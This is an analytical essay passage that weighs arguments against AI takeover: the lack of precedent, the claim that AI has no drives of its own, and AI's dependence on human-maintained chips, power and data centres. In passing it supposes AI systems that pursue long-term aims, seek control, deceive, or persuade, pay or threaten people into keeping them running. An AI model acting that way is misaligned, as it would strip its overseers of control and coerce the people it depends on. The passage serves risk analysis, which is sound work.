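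The no-precedent argument has an unusual weakness on the last question. A precedent for an AI takeover would appear only when the first takeover happened, whereas a fleet of bombers or a credit boom can be seen before the disaster it makes possible. Smaller incidents can give some warning, but only if people count them as evidence before anything worse happens.

The arguments also support one another less than they seem to. If training gave AI systems long-term aims of their own, the no-drive argument would fail, and the systems would also have a reason to acquire the control and the ability to deceive that RAND lists. A person could supply the harmful objective instead. LeCun and Zador accept that people will almost certainly use AI as a weapon, and a system that serves whatever goals people set for it would also serve the goals of a murderer.

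AI's need for human maintenance is, for now, the strongest part of the case that a takeover is unlikely. It depends on chip factories, power stations and data centres that people build and repair, and replacing all those people with robots would take years and be hard to hide. That makes human extinction caused by AI alone very unlikely in the next year or two. The need for maintenance gives much less protection against AI systems that can persuade, pay or threaten people into keeping the machines running.
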